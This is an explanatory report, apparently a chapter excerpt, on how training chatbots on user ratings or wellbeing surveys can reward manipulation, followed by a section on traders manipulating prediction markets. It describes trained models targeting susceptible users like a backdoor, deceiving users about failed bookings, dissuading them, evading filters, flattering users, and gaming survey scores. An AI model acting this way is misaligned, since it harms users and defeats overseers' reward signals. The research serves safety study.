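The researchers ran three existing tests on the trained models. The first measures how much a model's accuracy on quiz questions changes when the user suggests an answer. The second measures how much its feedback on an argument, poem or math solution changes when the user says they like it, dislike it or wrote it. The third estimates the chance that at least one of 25 completions of a sentence is toxic. Lower scores are better on all three.

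| Model | Shift in quiz accuracy | Shift in feedback | Chance of toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy-talk, all users susceptible | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy-talk, 2% susceptible | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy-talk, with added safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Action-advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

The model that targeted 2% of users scored about the same as the original, and the action-advice model scored slightly better. These tests don't include struggling users who ask for approval or the cues the first model used to identify susceptible people. Williams and colleagues compare that model's behavior to a backdoor, harmful behavior that appears only when a particular cue is present.

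A developer could instead use another AI model to check the chatbot's replies in situations like those used in training. But outside testers usually don't have access to those situations, and in these experiments the checking model often missed subtle manipulation.

### Safety data and filtering

The researchers first tried to prevent the harm by adding examples from two public safety datasets to each round of training. Even when these made up three-quarters of the training data, harmful behavior in therapy-talk barely declined. But the model's scores on the standard tests improved, as the table above shows, so a developer who relied on those tests would have concluded that the model had become safer.

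The researchers then used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before each round of training. They tried giving it a general instruction, a list of principles and a five-point harm scale. In another version, they kept the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best.

In therapy-talk and political-questions, the filter flagged most of the harmful replies. The model still learned from borderline conversations that passed the filter, and then produced replies harmful enough that the filter would have rejected them. This suggests that checking replies before users see them would work better in these classes than filtering the training data.

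In booking-assistance and action-advice, the filter missed much of the harm, although the researchers had told it that users could not see the booking errors and that hiding an error was deception. The filter stopped the model from lying about whether bookings had succeeded, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking. For example, it told a user who wanted a film festival pass but was worried about the subtitles that watching several subtitled films could be tiring.

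In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about these results, Carroll (2024) compared this to whack-a-mole. Removing one form of manipulation leaves the incentive in place, and the next form may be harder to detect.

Reading the model's reasoning might not solve the problem either. When the researchers asked a trained model to write down its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, even when, according to the notes, thousands of doctors were certain the drug would kill him. This reasoning may not reflect how the model chose its reply, and the researchers had to press it hard to explain its motives.

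### What the simulations leave open

These experiments do not show how often real users give gameable feedback, because the researchers instructed the simulated users to give it. The booking tool's constant failures were also artificial. Williams and colleagues argue that their results matter even if only a small minority of real users resemble the simulated ones, although a model would need a way to recognize that minority.

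Three of Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, behaved similarly, so the behavior was not unique to Llama. But all these models date from 2024 and are much weaker than current ones. A stronger model might be better at finding manipulative strategies, or its safety training might be harder to undo.

Researchers have since tested newer models for manipulation, but they examined finished models instead of training models on ratings. *CogManip* (2026) tests 13 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in conversations with a simulated user. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments on public policy, finance and health with people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. It measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics and how much people's beliefs and behavior change. Such tests can show whether a model manipulates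 people, but not whether it learned to do so from training on ratings.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that it had trained partly on users' ratings. The update reached all users by April 25. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on April 27 to reduce the problem and began restoring an earlier version the next day.

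OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, attributed it to too much focus on short-term feedback. Its later *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The company also said that users' ratings can favor agreeable replies and had probably amplified the problem.

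OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The results of its automated tests looked good, but none of the ones OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The users who had the update seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it despite the testers' doubts.

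The trial could not independently check for flattery, because it relied partly on the same kind of feedback as the training. Choosing the version users like best can also reward a version for influencing its users. Krueger and colleagues found hidden incentives of this kind in population-based training.

The episode shows that training partly on ratings can contribute to sycophancy in a widely used product. How much the ratings contributed is unclear, because OpenAI made several changes at once and called its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI's account also includes no evidence that the model targeted susceptible people or learned to change users' circumstances to earn better ratings. Targeting even a small group could have affected many people, since 2% of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users at the time would have been 10 million people.

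OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and block a release over concerns about a model's behavior even if users seemed to like the model. It also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Delayed measures, such as wellbeing surveys, can detect harm that appears after a conversation, but they also reward a model for lasting changes in the people who answer.

### How flattery affects people

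Experiments suggest that people reward flattery, even when it makes them less willing to repair a relationship. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, first measured how often 11 AI models endorsed what users had done. On average, the models did so about 50% more often than people did.

The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be at fault, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. In an example described by The Decoder, someone had left their trash hanging on a tree in a park with no trash cans. The top-voted human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their trash home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and said it was unfortunate that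 the park had no cans.

The 2025 preprint then reports two experiments with a total of 1,604 people. In one, participants read about a conflict and imagined themselves as the person asking for advice. They saw either a reply that endorsed this person's behavior or one that agreed with the human consensus that the person was wrong. In the other, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers made a sycophantic and a non-sycophantic version of the chatbot and randomly assigned each participant to one of them.

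Participants then answered questions on seven-point scales. The table shows how the sycophantic group's average answers differed from the other group's.

| Question | Imagined conflict | Participant's own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| How right they thought they were | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Quality of the chatbot's replies | 9% higher | 9% higher |

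Participants also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. The effects remained after the researchers accounted for differences in personality, demographics and attitudes to AI, so they were not limited to an especially vulnerable group. One possible reason for the effects is that the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person in the conflict less often. The version published in *Science* in 2026 includes three experiments.

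These results support a main assumption of Williams and colleagues, that some people reward replies that are bad for them. The 9% difference in rated quality is much smaller than the changes in the simulations, but a consistent difference could still influence training that repeatedly favors higher-rated replies.

The study's evidence of dependence is weaker because it measured only participants' reported trust and willingness to return, not their later use. Willingness to repair a relationship is also an intention that people may not act on. Both groups received advice from an AI, so some of the difference between them may have arisen because the less flattering replies made people doubt themselves.

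Flattery not only pleased the participants but also changed how they judged their own behavior. But they rated the chatbot immediately after the conversation, so the experiments don't show whether that change would lead them to give higher ratings later. If it did, training on long-term ratings could reward a chatbot for making its users more certain that they were right.

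## A wellbeing survey becomes the reward

A developer could ask users how their lives are going a few weeks after a reply, instead of asking them to rate it immediately. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that large language model providers should offer at least one opt-in mode optimized for long-term wellbeing. They accept training on instant ratings for tasks like coding and summarizing, where users can tell immediately whether the model succeeded. The new mode would be for relationships, hard decisions and long-term goals, where the reply a person wants to hear may not be the one that helps.

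One of their examples is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about a romantic interest's ambiguous signals. The reply "They're probably just busy" is comforting and may be right on any given day. But if the chatbot repeats it for weeks, the user may put off facing the situation, and no rating of a single reply would reflect that harm.

Anderson and colleagues suggest asking consenting users follow-up questions days or weeks after a conversation. The questions could come from established questionnaires, such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale, or ask about regret or progress towards the user's own goals. Developers would first use the answers only to evaluate the chatbot, and would train on them after validating them. In training, they could favor whole conversations that left people with less regret.

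Critics might call such a chatbot paternalistic. Anderson and colleagues answer that users should choose its role: a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. A coach would have to give its reasons, and the user could overrule it. Critics might also find the follow-ups noisy and intrusive. Anderson and colleagues agree that measurement is difficult, but point out that companies already optimize for engagement and retention, and nobody audits how this affects people's lives.

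Recommender companies have used a shorter-term version of the idea. YouTube has asked some viewers to rate videos they had watched, and trained a model to predict how other viewers would answer. The predictions help YouTube distinguish videos that people valued from those they only clicked on.

### What a later answer can correct

A user who rates advice immediately has to guess how it will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that guess. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, compare this "foresight" rating with a "hindsight" rating, which the user gives after seeing the result. Let m be the chatbot's message, d(m) the decision the user makes after reading it, and U(s, d) how well decision d turns out if the facts are s. In simplified form, the two values are

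foresight = Σ b(s | m) × U(s, d(m)),

hindsight = Σ P(s) × U(s, d(m)),

where b(s | m) is the probability the user gives to s after reading the message, and P(s) is the probability of s regardless of what the chatbot wrote. In hindsight, the message affects the value only through the user's decision.

Suppose a customer wants a television with 8K resolution, and the store has none. A suitable purchase is worth 1, an unsuitable one −1 and no purchase 0. The chatbot falsely claims that one model has 8K, and the customer, who is 95% sure this is true, buys it. The foresight value is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, but the hindsight value is −1. If the chatbot had told the truth, the customer would have bought nothing and both values would have been 0. Lying therefore scores higher than telling the truth under foresight, but lower under hindsight.

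Liang and colleagues simulate consequences because waiting for real ones would be slow and exposing people to bad ones would be unethical. In their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), a simulated customer talks to the chatbot and makes a decision, a language model generates the likely result, and the simulated customer then judges the conversation. The developer can have that model work out the facts without using the conversation. Its mistakes are then unrelated to what the chatbot said, and the chatbot gains nothing by distorting the facts.

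The researchers trained small Llama models to give advice on shopping, restaurants and university courses. When they trained a shopping chatbot on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose but the customers' true utility fell below zero. When they trained it on hindsight ratings, both satisfaction and true utility rose.

They then tested two of the trained shopping chatbots on 200 people. Each participant had a requirement to meet, asked the chatbot about products whose features were hidden, and decided whether to buy. After participants rated the chatbot, buyers learned whether their product met the requirement. Everyone then rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

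| Chatbot's training | Immediate rating (1–5) | Hindsight rating (1–5) | True utility (−1 to 1) | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Simulated hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost equal, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the more honest chatbot.

In these tests, however, the customer's preferences never changed, and the theory assumes that they don't. A customer who needed 8K resolution at the start still needed it at the second rating. People answering a wellbeing survey may have changed their standards and goals since the conversation, perhaps because of it. Liang and colleagues remove the reward for giving users false expectations about an outcome, but a chatbot could still gain by changing how users judge that outcome.

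### Better scores without better lives

Suppose a developer asks users every three weeks how satisfied they are with their lives, from 0 to 10, and trains a chatbot to raise the average.

One way to raise the survey score is to lower people's expectations. For example, a user might answer with 5, plus how good their life is, minus how good they expected it to be. If their life is a 6 and they expected an 8, they answer 3. If the chatbot persuades them that 6 is all anyone can hope for, they answer 5. The answer rises by the same two points for someone coming to terms with a permanent disability, who may benefit from expecting less, and for someone who could leave a cruel partner, who may be harmed by it.

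The numbers can also change meaning. After many conversations about people in desperate circumstances, a user might rate an ordinary bad week a 6 instead of the 4 they would once have given it, even though it feels just as bad. Health researchers call such changes in people's standards "response shift". One check is to ask the user to rate an earlier week again. If they now give that week a 6 too, their life has probably not improved, although they may be misremembering the earlier week.

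Dependence is harder to separate from real help. A chatbot that comforts a lonely user every evening may improve the answer they give the next morning, even as they lose touch with their friends. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, ran a 28-day study with OpenAI in which 981 people had daily five-minute conversations with an AI. People's preferences for discussing personal matters shifted away from humans and towards AI, but only when the conversations turned personal. In separate experiments, a single five-minute chat made people more willing to choose an AI again, even if they had originally asked for a human. The study measured whom people preferred to talk to, which doesn't show that they saw their friends less.

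The timing of the survey could decide whether dependence looks good or bad. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters, twice, about a year apart. Sustained companionship with an AI predicted lower wellbeing, and less contact with other people accounted for the link. A chatbot might score well after three weeks for a habit that would lower its score after a year. But the study was observational, so people whose lives were already getting worse may have turned to AI companions.

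A chatbot could also steer people towards goals that are easy to satisfy. A student who hopes to become a surgeon faces years of stress and may fail, whereas one who gives up the idea might report being content within weeks. There is some evidence that talking to an AI can weaken people's commitment to their plans. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) analyzes a trial that randomly assigned people to spend ten days reflecting on their careers, either with GPT-4o or in an online journal. Those who talked to the AI ended up less committed to their career plans. Some may have had good reason to reconsider, and nobody had rewarded the AI for changing their minds.

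### When unhappy users stop answering

The average can rise even if no user's wellbeing changes. Suppose 80 users would answer 7 and 20 would answer 2. The average is (80 × 7 + 20 × 2)/100 = 6.0. If the 20 unhappy users leave, the average becomes 7.0. The developer would see the same increase if the chatbot had raised all 100 users' wellbeing by one point.

Losing only some of them also helps. If ten of the unhappy users leave, the average is about 6.4. More generally, if user i would give score sᵢ and has probability aᵢ of answering, the average will be close to

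Σ aᵢsᵢ / Σ aᵢ.

A chatbot can raise this figure by increasing the scores, or by making people with low scores less likely to answer. It might discourage them from answering by being curt or by giving them advice they find useless. Similarly, the simulated news site's audience became easier to predict when readers with unusual tastes left.

Long studies often lose many participants. Only 439 (37%) of the 1,182 people who answered the first survey in *Living with AI Companions* answered the second. The researchers used a Heckman correction, which adjusts the results for estimated differences between people who return and those who don't. It relies on assumptions about why people dropped out. The researchers also kept 108 people who had stopped using chatbots, whom a company surveying only its active users would have missed.

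A developer could instead fill in the missing answers. If each of the 20 departed users keeps their last score of 2, the average returns to 6.0. This still hides any decline between a user's last answer and their departure. Counting each missing answer as 0 gives an average of 5.6, which penalizes the chatbot for driving people away but rewards it for pestering them until they respond. Predicting the answers with a model, as YouTube has done, works only if people who answer resemble those who don't.

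### Which version of the user should decide?

Even if everyone answered truthfully, the developer would have to decide whose judgment to use when a person changes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this problem mathematically. In ordinary training, an AI maximizes the sum of its rewards over time. They write the reward at time t as

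R(sₜ, aₜ; θ),

where sₜ is the situation, aₜ is the AI's action and θ stands for the person's preferences, beliefs and emotions. If the AI's actions can change θ, the same action can be good by one version of the person's standards and bad by another's. Someone has to choose which θ to use.

In the main example, Alice has health problems and asks an AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant is trained to maximize her future satisfaction, so it soothes her worries about her health instead. Alice goes back to eating badly and is truly satisfied, although her earlier self would have been horrified.

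The scores below are invented to illustrate how the choice affects what the assistant does. Each row gives an approach, how Alice feels about food afterwards, and how two versions of her would rate the result.

| Assistant's approach | Alice afterwards | Rating by health-minded Alice | Rating by relaxed Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | Health-minded | 5 | 5 |
| Urges her to eat well | Health-minded | 7 | 4 |
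| Soothes her worries | Relaxed | 3 | 8 |
| Finds healthy meals she enjoys | Health-minded | 6 | 6 |

If Alice is surveyed three weeks later, the AI is scored by the preferences she has by then. Soothing her gets the highest score, 8, because it also changes her into someone who approves of being soothed. Carroll and colleagues say this standard lets the AI influence people without restriction. They consider ordinary training on human feedback similar, because raters judge a reply when it may already have persuaded them.

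**The earlier self.** If the earlier, health-minded Alice decides, the assistant urges her to eat well. This protects her original wishes but can lock in bad ones. In another of the paper's examples, a therapy chatbot learns the preferences of a man who endorses his own unhealthy thought patterns. It keeps encouraging those patterns, even though he would later have questioned them. This standard also doesn't always prevent influence. A man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet would want the AI to make him one, even if he would hate the life once he had it.

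**The counterfactual self.** The developer could judge the assistant by the values of the person Alice would have become without it. The assistant should then urge her on if she would have stayed health-minded, and soothe her if she would have relaxed anyway. The recommender researchers who used preferences under random recommendations were trying to approximate this standard. Its drawback is that the assistant gets no credit for helping people develop better values than they would have reached alone.

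Carroll and colleagues also consider letting people judge each action by the standards they hold at the time. In their example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories but would come to love them if he saw enough. Showing him the first one scores −100, and each one after that scores +100. By the third, the AI has made a net gain by turning him into a conspiracy theorist.

The most cautious standard permits only policies that every possible version of the person would rate at least as highly as having no AI. The AI also can't choose a permitted policy if some versions would rate another permitted policy higher and none would rate it lower. For Alice, this leaves the healthy meals she enjoys. For Bob, the AI can only do nothing, because one version of him always wants conspiracy theories and the other never does.

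The other three of the paper's eight standards are to choose one version of the person as the authority, to consider only the next moment, and to forbid any influence on preferences. Each of the eight either permits influence that people might not want or makes the AI too cautious to be useful. Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no general solution, although they note that people often help one another acceptably without one.

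A later survey can reveal hidden harms, as when clickbait gets a click today but makes the viewer distrust the site next month. YouTube explored longer time horizons partly for this reason. But a longer horizon also gives an AI more time to benefit from changing someone. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simple case in which the AI can permanently switch a person from one set of preferences to another. If the AI is rewarded on moment-by-moment judgments and can earn a higher average reward after the switch than it ever could without it, then over a long enough period its best strategy is to make the switch.

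### Trials of AI advice

Few trials have followed people long enough to see whether AI advice improves their lives. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,302 adults in the United Kingdom for one 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies and interests. Participants answered questions about their wellbeing before the conversation, immediately after it and two to three weeks later, when about 95% returned.

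Of those who discussed a personal problem, 76% later reported following the AI's advice, compared with 60% of the control group, who had talked about hobbies. But their wellbeing was no better than the control group's. On a score combining ten questionnaires, the advice group did 0.09 worse just after the conversation and 0.02 worse at follow-up, with a 95% interval at follow-up from 0.07 worse to 0.04 better. Participants did 0.05 better at follow-up if the AI had personal information about them than if it did not, but still no better than the control group.

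The researchers also asked whether the advice had made people feel better. Those who followed it answered about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who didn't. The gap was just as large among people who had received advice about hobbies, so a developer could not take it as proof that the advice worked. People who follow advice may be more motivated to begin with, or may think the researchers expect them to report an improvement.

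An AI designed for wellbeing can do better on some measures. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which Flourish, a wellbeing app for students, improved self-reported positive emotions. Part of the benefit came from preventing a decline that occurred among students without the app.

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) studied people who discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days to get advice. Some participants used a chatbot that remembered previous conversations, some used one that had their answers to a long questionnaire, and the rest used one with no personal information. The study did not measure general wellbeing. Its closest measures were participants' confidence in handling difficulties and their regret about what they had shared, and personalization had no detectable effect on either.

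Over the five days, people in all three groups came to find the chatbot more useful and feel closer to it. Those with the non-personalized chatbot or the one with memory also became less comfortable asking other people for advice. Those whose chatbot had their questionnaire answers did not become less comfortable asking friends or experts. A developer who tracked only how useful people found the chatbot would have missed the drop in comfort. Everyone in the study talked to an AI, so the study can't show how their comfort would have changed without one. The results also cover only the 992 people who finished and passed at least one attention check. About 10% of those who started dropped out, at similar rates in each group.

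The studies by Luettgau and colleagues and by Akbulut and colleagues could not have shown a chatbot gaming a wellbeing survey, because both teams gave existing models instructions instead of training them on participants' answers. The small effects in the first trial still suggest a problem for such training. If good advice barely changes the score, a slight change in who answers, or in how they use the scale, could change it more than the advice does.

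### Checking the survey

A developer can compare users with a randomized holdout, a group chosen by chance to go without the new chatbot. The comparison is needed because people often seek help when they feel worst and would recover without it. If users' average wellbeing score rises from 4 to 6 in three weeks, and the holdout group's does too, the chatbot has probably had no effect. Luettgau and colleagues needed a control group to tell that advice on personal problems offered no extra benefit.

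To guard against selective dropout, the developer must keep trying to reach everyone in both groups, including people who quit. The Flourish researchers included all participants in their analysis, however much they used the app. But the developer can't tell from a holdout whether the chatbot has changed what a 6 means to its users. A holdout can also make dependence look like a benefit. If the developer takes the chatbot away from people who already rely on it, they may become miserable, and the chatbot will seem to have been improving their lives. Comparing new users with people who have never used the chatbot avoids this problem, but the comparison gets harder to make as chatbots become common.

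Behavioral measures don't depend on how people use a rating scale. Liang and colleagues could see whether buyers returned a product, and a wellbeing study might record sleep or time spent with friends. Such measures can also show changes that people don't notice. In the relationship-advice study, how much people said they disclosed did not differ between groups, but in the conversation logs, disclosures appeared to increase faster with the chatbot that had memory. Behavior can be ambiguous, though. Someone who leaves a job may be escaping a bad employer or acting on bad advice. And if the developer rewards the chatbot for a particular behavior, such as seeing friends twice a week, the chatbot may push people to do it whether or not they benefit.

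Friends, relatives or therapists could also report on the user. They might notice that someone has become withdrawn while reporting high satisfaction. They could also describe effects on other people, which Anderson and colleagues say current training mostly ignores. But they have their own interests, and a controlling partner might give the best report when the user becomes more obedient. Collecting these reports would also intrude on both people's privacy, and the most isolated users may have nobody who could report on them. A chatbot that influences whom the user spends time with can also affect who is left to report.

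Finally, the developer can use the survey only for evaluation, not training, so that the chatbot gets no direct reward for changing the answers. But if the developer tests many versions and releases the one with the highest score, selection can bring the incentive back, as it did in population-based training. Selection also exaggerates progress. If 20 versions are equally good and each average has a standard error of 0.1 points, the best of them will appear about 0.19 points better than it really is. Using the survey only to block versions that do clearly worse than the holdout group would reduce this pressure.

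Anderson and colleagues would use the measures first for evaluation, then for training once they had been validated. But validating a survey before anyone trains on it shows only that its scores matched how people's lives were going when no chatbot was being rewarded for raising those scores.

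## Traders in prediction markets act on the events they bet on

Prediction markets pay people according to outcomes, and some of those people can change the outcomes. Dai, Jia and Yu report in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) that monthly trading on two such markets, Kalshi and Polymarket, rose from under $5 billion in September 2025 to about $24 billion in April 2026. There is now some evidence of what traders do when they can influence the events they bet on.

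### How a contract pays

A typical contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Chen and Pennock (2010), in *Designing Markets for Prediction*, give the example of a contract on whether avian flu would reach the United States by a certain date. If the contract costs 40 cents, a trader who thinks the chance is 60% expects to gain 20 cents by buying, while a trader who thinks it is 25% expects to gain 15 cents by selling. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down, so people read the price as a probability.

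This rewards accuracy in much the same way as a proper scoring rule. The economist Robin Hanson observed that one can build a market from such a rule, as *An Axiomatic Study of Scoring Rule Markets* (2017) recounts. Each trader replaces the current forecast with a new one and receives the new forecast's score minus the old one's. Under the quadratic rule, a trader who moves the forecast from 50% to 70% gains 0.32 if the event happens and loses 0.48 if it doesn't. Buying 0.8 contracts at an average price of 60 cents has the same result. A trader who believes the chance is 70% expects to gain 0.08 from this move, and less from moving to any other forecast.

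### When causing the event is profitable

Suppose a trader buys n contracts at price c and can then cause the event at a cost of k. The profit is

n − nc − k,

so the plan pays whenever the payout, n, exceeds the purchase price, nc, plus the cost of acting, k.

For example, an engineer spends $500 on 10,000 contracts, at 5 cents each, that her company's product will miss its release date. She then delays the product, which costs her a $3,000 bonus. The contracts pay $10,000, so she makes $6,500. If the contracts had cost 50 cents each, her $500 would have bought only 1,000 of them, and she would have lost money by delaying the product. A trader with a fixed budget therefore earns most by causing an event that other traders think is unlikely, as long as enough of them are willing to sell.

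Once the engineer has bought the contracts, she has spent the $500 whether or not she interferes. If the product would be late anyway with probability q, causing the delay is worthwhile when n(1 − q) > k. With 10,000 contracts and q at 5%, she gains from any method that costs less than $9,500. So someone who bought contracts without planning to interfere can later have a strong reason to do so.

Traders often don't act on the events they bet on because doing so isn't worth it to them. *Incentive compatibility in prediction markets* (Di, Dimitrov and He, 2019) models two employees who work on a project and also bet on its success. If they would be equally well off working hard or slacking, apart from their bets, the market can lead them to slack and misreport their beliefs. But if one option is sufficiently more attractive apart from the bets, they make the same choice they would have made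 without the market and report honestly.

### Paying forecasters without rewarding harm

In *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) looked for payment rules that would give forecasters no incentive to cause harm. They worried that a market on terrorist attacks might encourage terrorism, and that a company's internal market on a product release might encourage sabotage. In their model, forecasters report probabilities and can also take actions that affect the outcome. A mechanism is "principal-aligned" if it never rewards forecasters for actions that make the principal, the party seeking the forecast, worse off. They identify which proper scoring rules have this property.

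With two outcomes, the payment after the good outcome must be at least as high as the payment after the bad one, whatever the forecast was. The quadratic rule doesn't meet this condition. A forecaster who gives the product a 10% chance of being on time receives −0.62 if it is on time and 0.98 if it is late. The company could fix this by adding a bonus of 2 for a timely release, which raises the first payment to 1.38. Since the bonus doesn't depend on the forecast, an honest forecast still has the highest expected payment.

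The bonuses are expensive because every trader who might gain from sabotage needs a separate one. In Hanson's market, each trader is paid their own score minus the previous trader's, so the total payout doesn't grow with the number of traders. Starting from 50%, the company pays at most 0.50 under the quadratic rule. With the bonuses, the company would pay 200 for a timely release if 100 traders each found the forecast at 50% and left it about there. An entry fee would recover only part of this, because a large fee would keep out traders who expect the product to be late and so don't expect a bonus.

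Shi and colleagues prove that no other design avoids the problem. With n forecasters, any principal-aligned mechanism must pay roughly n times as much in the worst case as one that ignores sabotage. They find a similar result when the principal's preferences are uncertain or the forecasters can take only certain actions.

A bonus is more practical when there are only one or two forecasters. Bacon, Chen and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting Your Own Effort*, consider a worker who helps predict when a task will be finished and also controls how fast it goes. If the worker's penalty is the squared error, someone who predicted six days and could finish in four does better by waiting. One of the rules that Bacon and colleagues propose removes this incentive. For a task that takes at most ten days, it could be

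score = 2xy − y² − 20x,

where y is the predicted number of days and x is the actual number. The best prediction is still the average time the worker expects to need. But after a prediction of six days, each day of delay costs 8 points, so the worker finishes as soon as possible.

These remedies require a principal who knows which outcome is better and will pay to encourage it. A public market on a war or an election has traders on both sides and usually no such principal.

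### Knowing the outcome and changing it

An employee who has seen the release schedule can profit from it without affecting the release. She takes money from less informed traders, but her trades make the price more accurate. An employee who delays the release to win a bet makes her forecast accurate by changing the event. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing whether the outcome would have been different if the employee had held no contracts.

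Public debate often confuses trading on inside knowledge with trading on an outcome one can influence. Hanke and Koppl (2026), in *Big Players ravage prediction markets*, quote the European Securities and Markets Authority's conclusion that these markets are "rife with insider trading", which is about knowledge, but their own argument is about influence. They trust market prices on hurricanes, which no trader can affect, but not on interest rates if the officials who set them can also bet. They add that when powerful people can both bet on an outcome and influence it, ordinary traders put less effort into studying the world and more into guessing what those people will do. Their main example is two Federal Reserve officials who traded heavily in 2020 while the Fed was supporting financial markets. It shows a conflict of interest, but not that either official changed a policy to make money.

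Changing the outcome can be very easy. In October 2025, Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, ended an earnings call by reading out a list of words that people had bet would be said on the call, including "Bitcoin", "staking" and "Web3". Reading the list took him a few seconds, and the contracts on those words depended on his choice to do so, whether or not he had a stake in them.

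Traders can also target the report that settles a contract. Techdirt's *Prediction Markets Promised Better Information* (2026) describes the case of Emanuel Fabian, a military correspondent for *The Times of Israel*. On March 10, 2026, he reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground outside Jerusalem. People had bet more than $14 million on Polymarket about when Iran would strike Israel. Intercepted missiles didn't count, so some bettors stood to lose because Fabian had written that the warhead reached the ground.

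Bettors first asked Fabian politely to correct the story. Someone then circulated a fake screenshot in which he appeared to agree, and a bettor offered another journalist a share of the winnings to persuade him. A man who said he would lose $900,000 then threatened Fabian's life and mentioned his family. Fabian didn't change the report. The missile had already landed, so the bettors could only try to change the record of it. Someone with $900,000 at stake might go to great lengths for even a small chance of changing 150 words.

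### Five-minute bets on Bitcoin

These cases don't show how common interference is. Dai and colleagues, at Stanford University and Singapore Management University, could study thousands of bets because Polymarket records every trade on a public blockchain. They examined a contract that pays $1 if the price of Bitcoin is at least as high at the end of a five-minute period as at the start. A service called Chainlink supplies both prices by combining data from many exchanges. A trader who holds the contract can therefore buy or sell Bitcoin just before the period ends to push the final price to the winning side of the starting price.

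The contract launched on February 12, 2026. The researchers compared trading on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, before and after the launch, using data from July 2025 to April 2026 that included about 16,000 five-minute contracts. After the launch, net buying or selling on Binance in the last ten seconds of each five-minute period was about 50% higher. The increase was 3.9 times as large when the bet was nearly even, which is when moving the price is most likely to change the outcome. The price move then partly reversed within ten seconds, by about a quarter in the nearly even cases. If the late trades had reflected real news about Bitcoin, the price should have stayed at its new level.

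The researchers classified the tenth of periods with the most unusual late trading as manipulated. They then looked at how often the less favored side won when the late trading was in its favor:

| Market's view just before the end | Normal periods | Manipulated periods |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly even | 41% | 65% |
| Favorite has a 90–100% chance | 1% | 34% |

These upsets don't prove intent, because any large late trade against the favorite would make them more common. One innocent explanation is hedging, in which a trader who has sold contracts buys Bitcoin to offset the risk. But when a bet is almost decided, very little risk is left to offset, and a hedger would normally trade throughout the five minutes instead of in one burst at the end.

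Dai and colleagues identified 821 likely manipulators among roughly 243,000 accounts. These accounts made $8.2 million in the manipulated periods and broke even in the rest, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million in the manipulated periods. The researchers selected the accounts by their profits, so some may belong to lucky traders. They measured price pushes only on Binance, where the price finished on the same side of the line as the official result about 85% of the time.

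One of the two remedies they suggest is a longer contract, which gives other traders more time to move the price away from the line. In their model, a push can decide the bet only if earlier buy and sell orders almost exactly balance. If 30% of those orders come from traders who know Bitcoin's true value, the chance of such a balance is 50% after one order, 31% after four and about 7% after twenty. In the data, trading rose by only about 7% at the end of Polymarket's fifteen-minute contracts, and the price did not reverse afterwards.

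The other remedy is to settle the contract on an average price. Polymarket adopted this in August 2026, a few weeks after the press reported the study's first version, and was soon using an average over the last 60 seconds. With that average, a push in the last ten seconds moves the settlement price only a sixth as much. The unusual late trading largely disappeared, and large late trades no longer produced extra upsets. In the 79 days before the change, 921 accounts that the researchers identified as manipulators made $7.4 million in manipulated periods. In an equally long period afterwards, they made $8,000. Some of that drop would be expected if accounts had been identified as manipulators because they were lucky, but luck can't explain the drop in late trading. The researchers also found no sign that manipulators had started spreading their pushes over the full minute.

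### Traders too small to matter

Defenders of prediction markets can reply that most traders are too small to affect a large event. One voter with a bet on an election almost never decides it. Di and colleagues note that nobody has shown that voters change their votes to win such bets.

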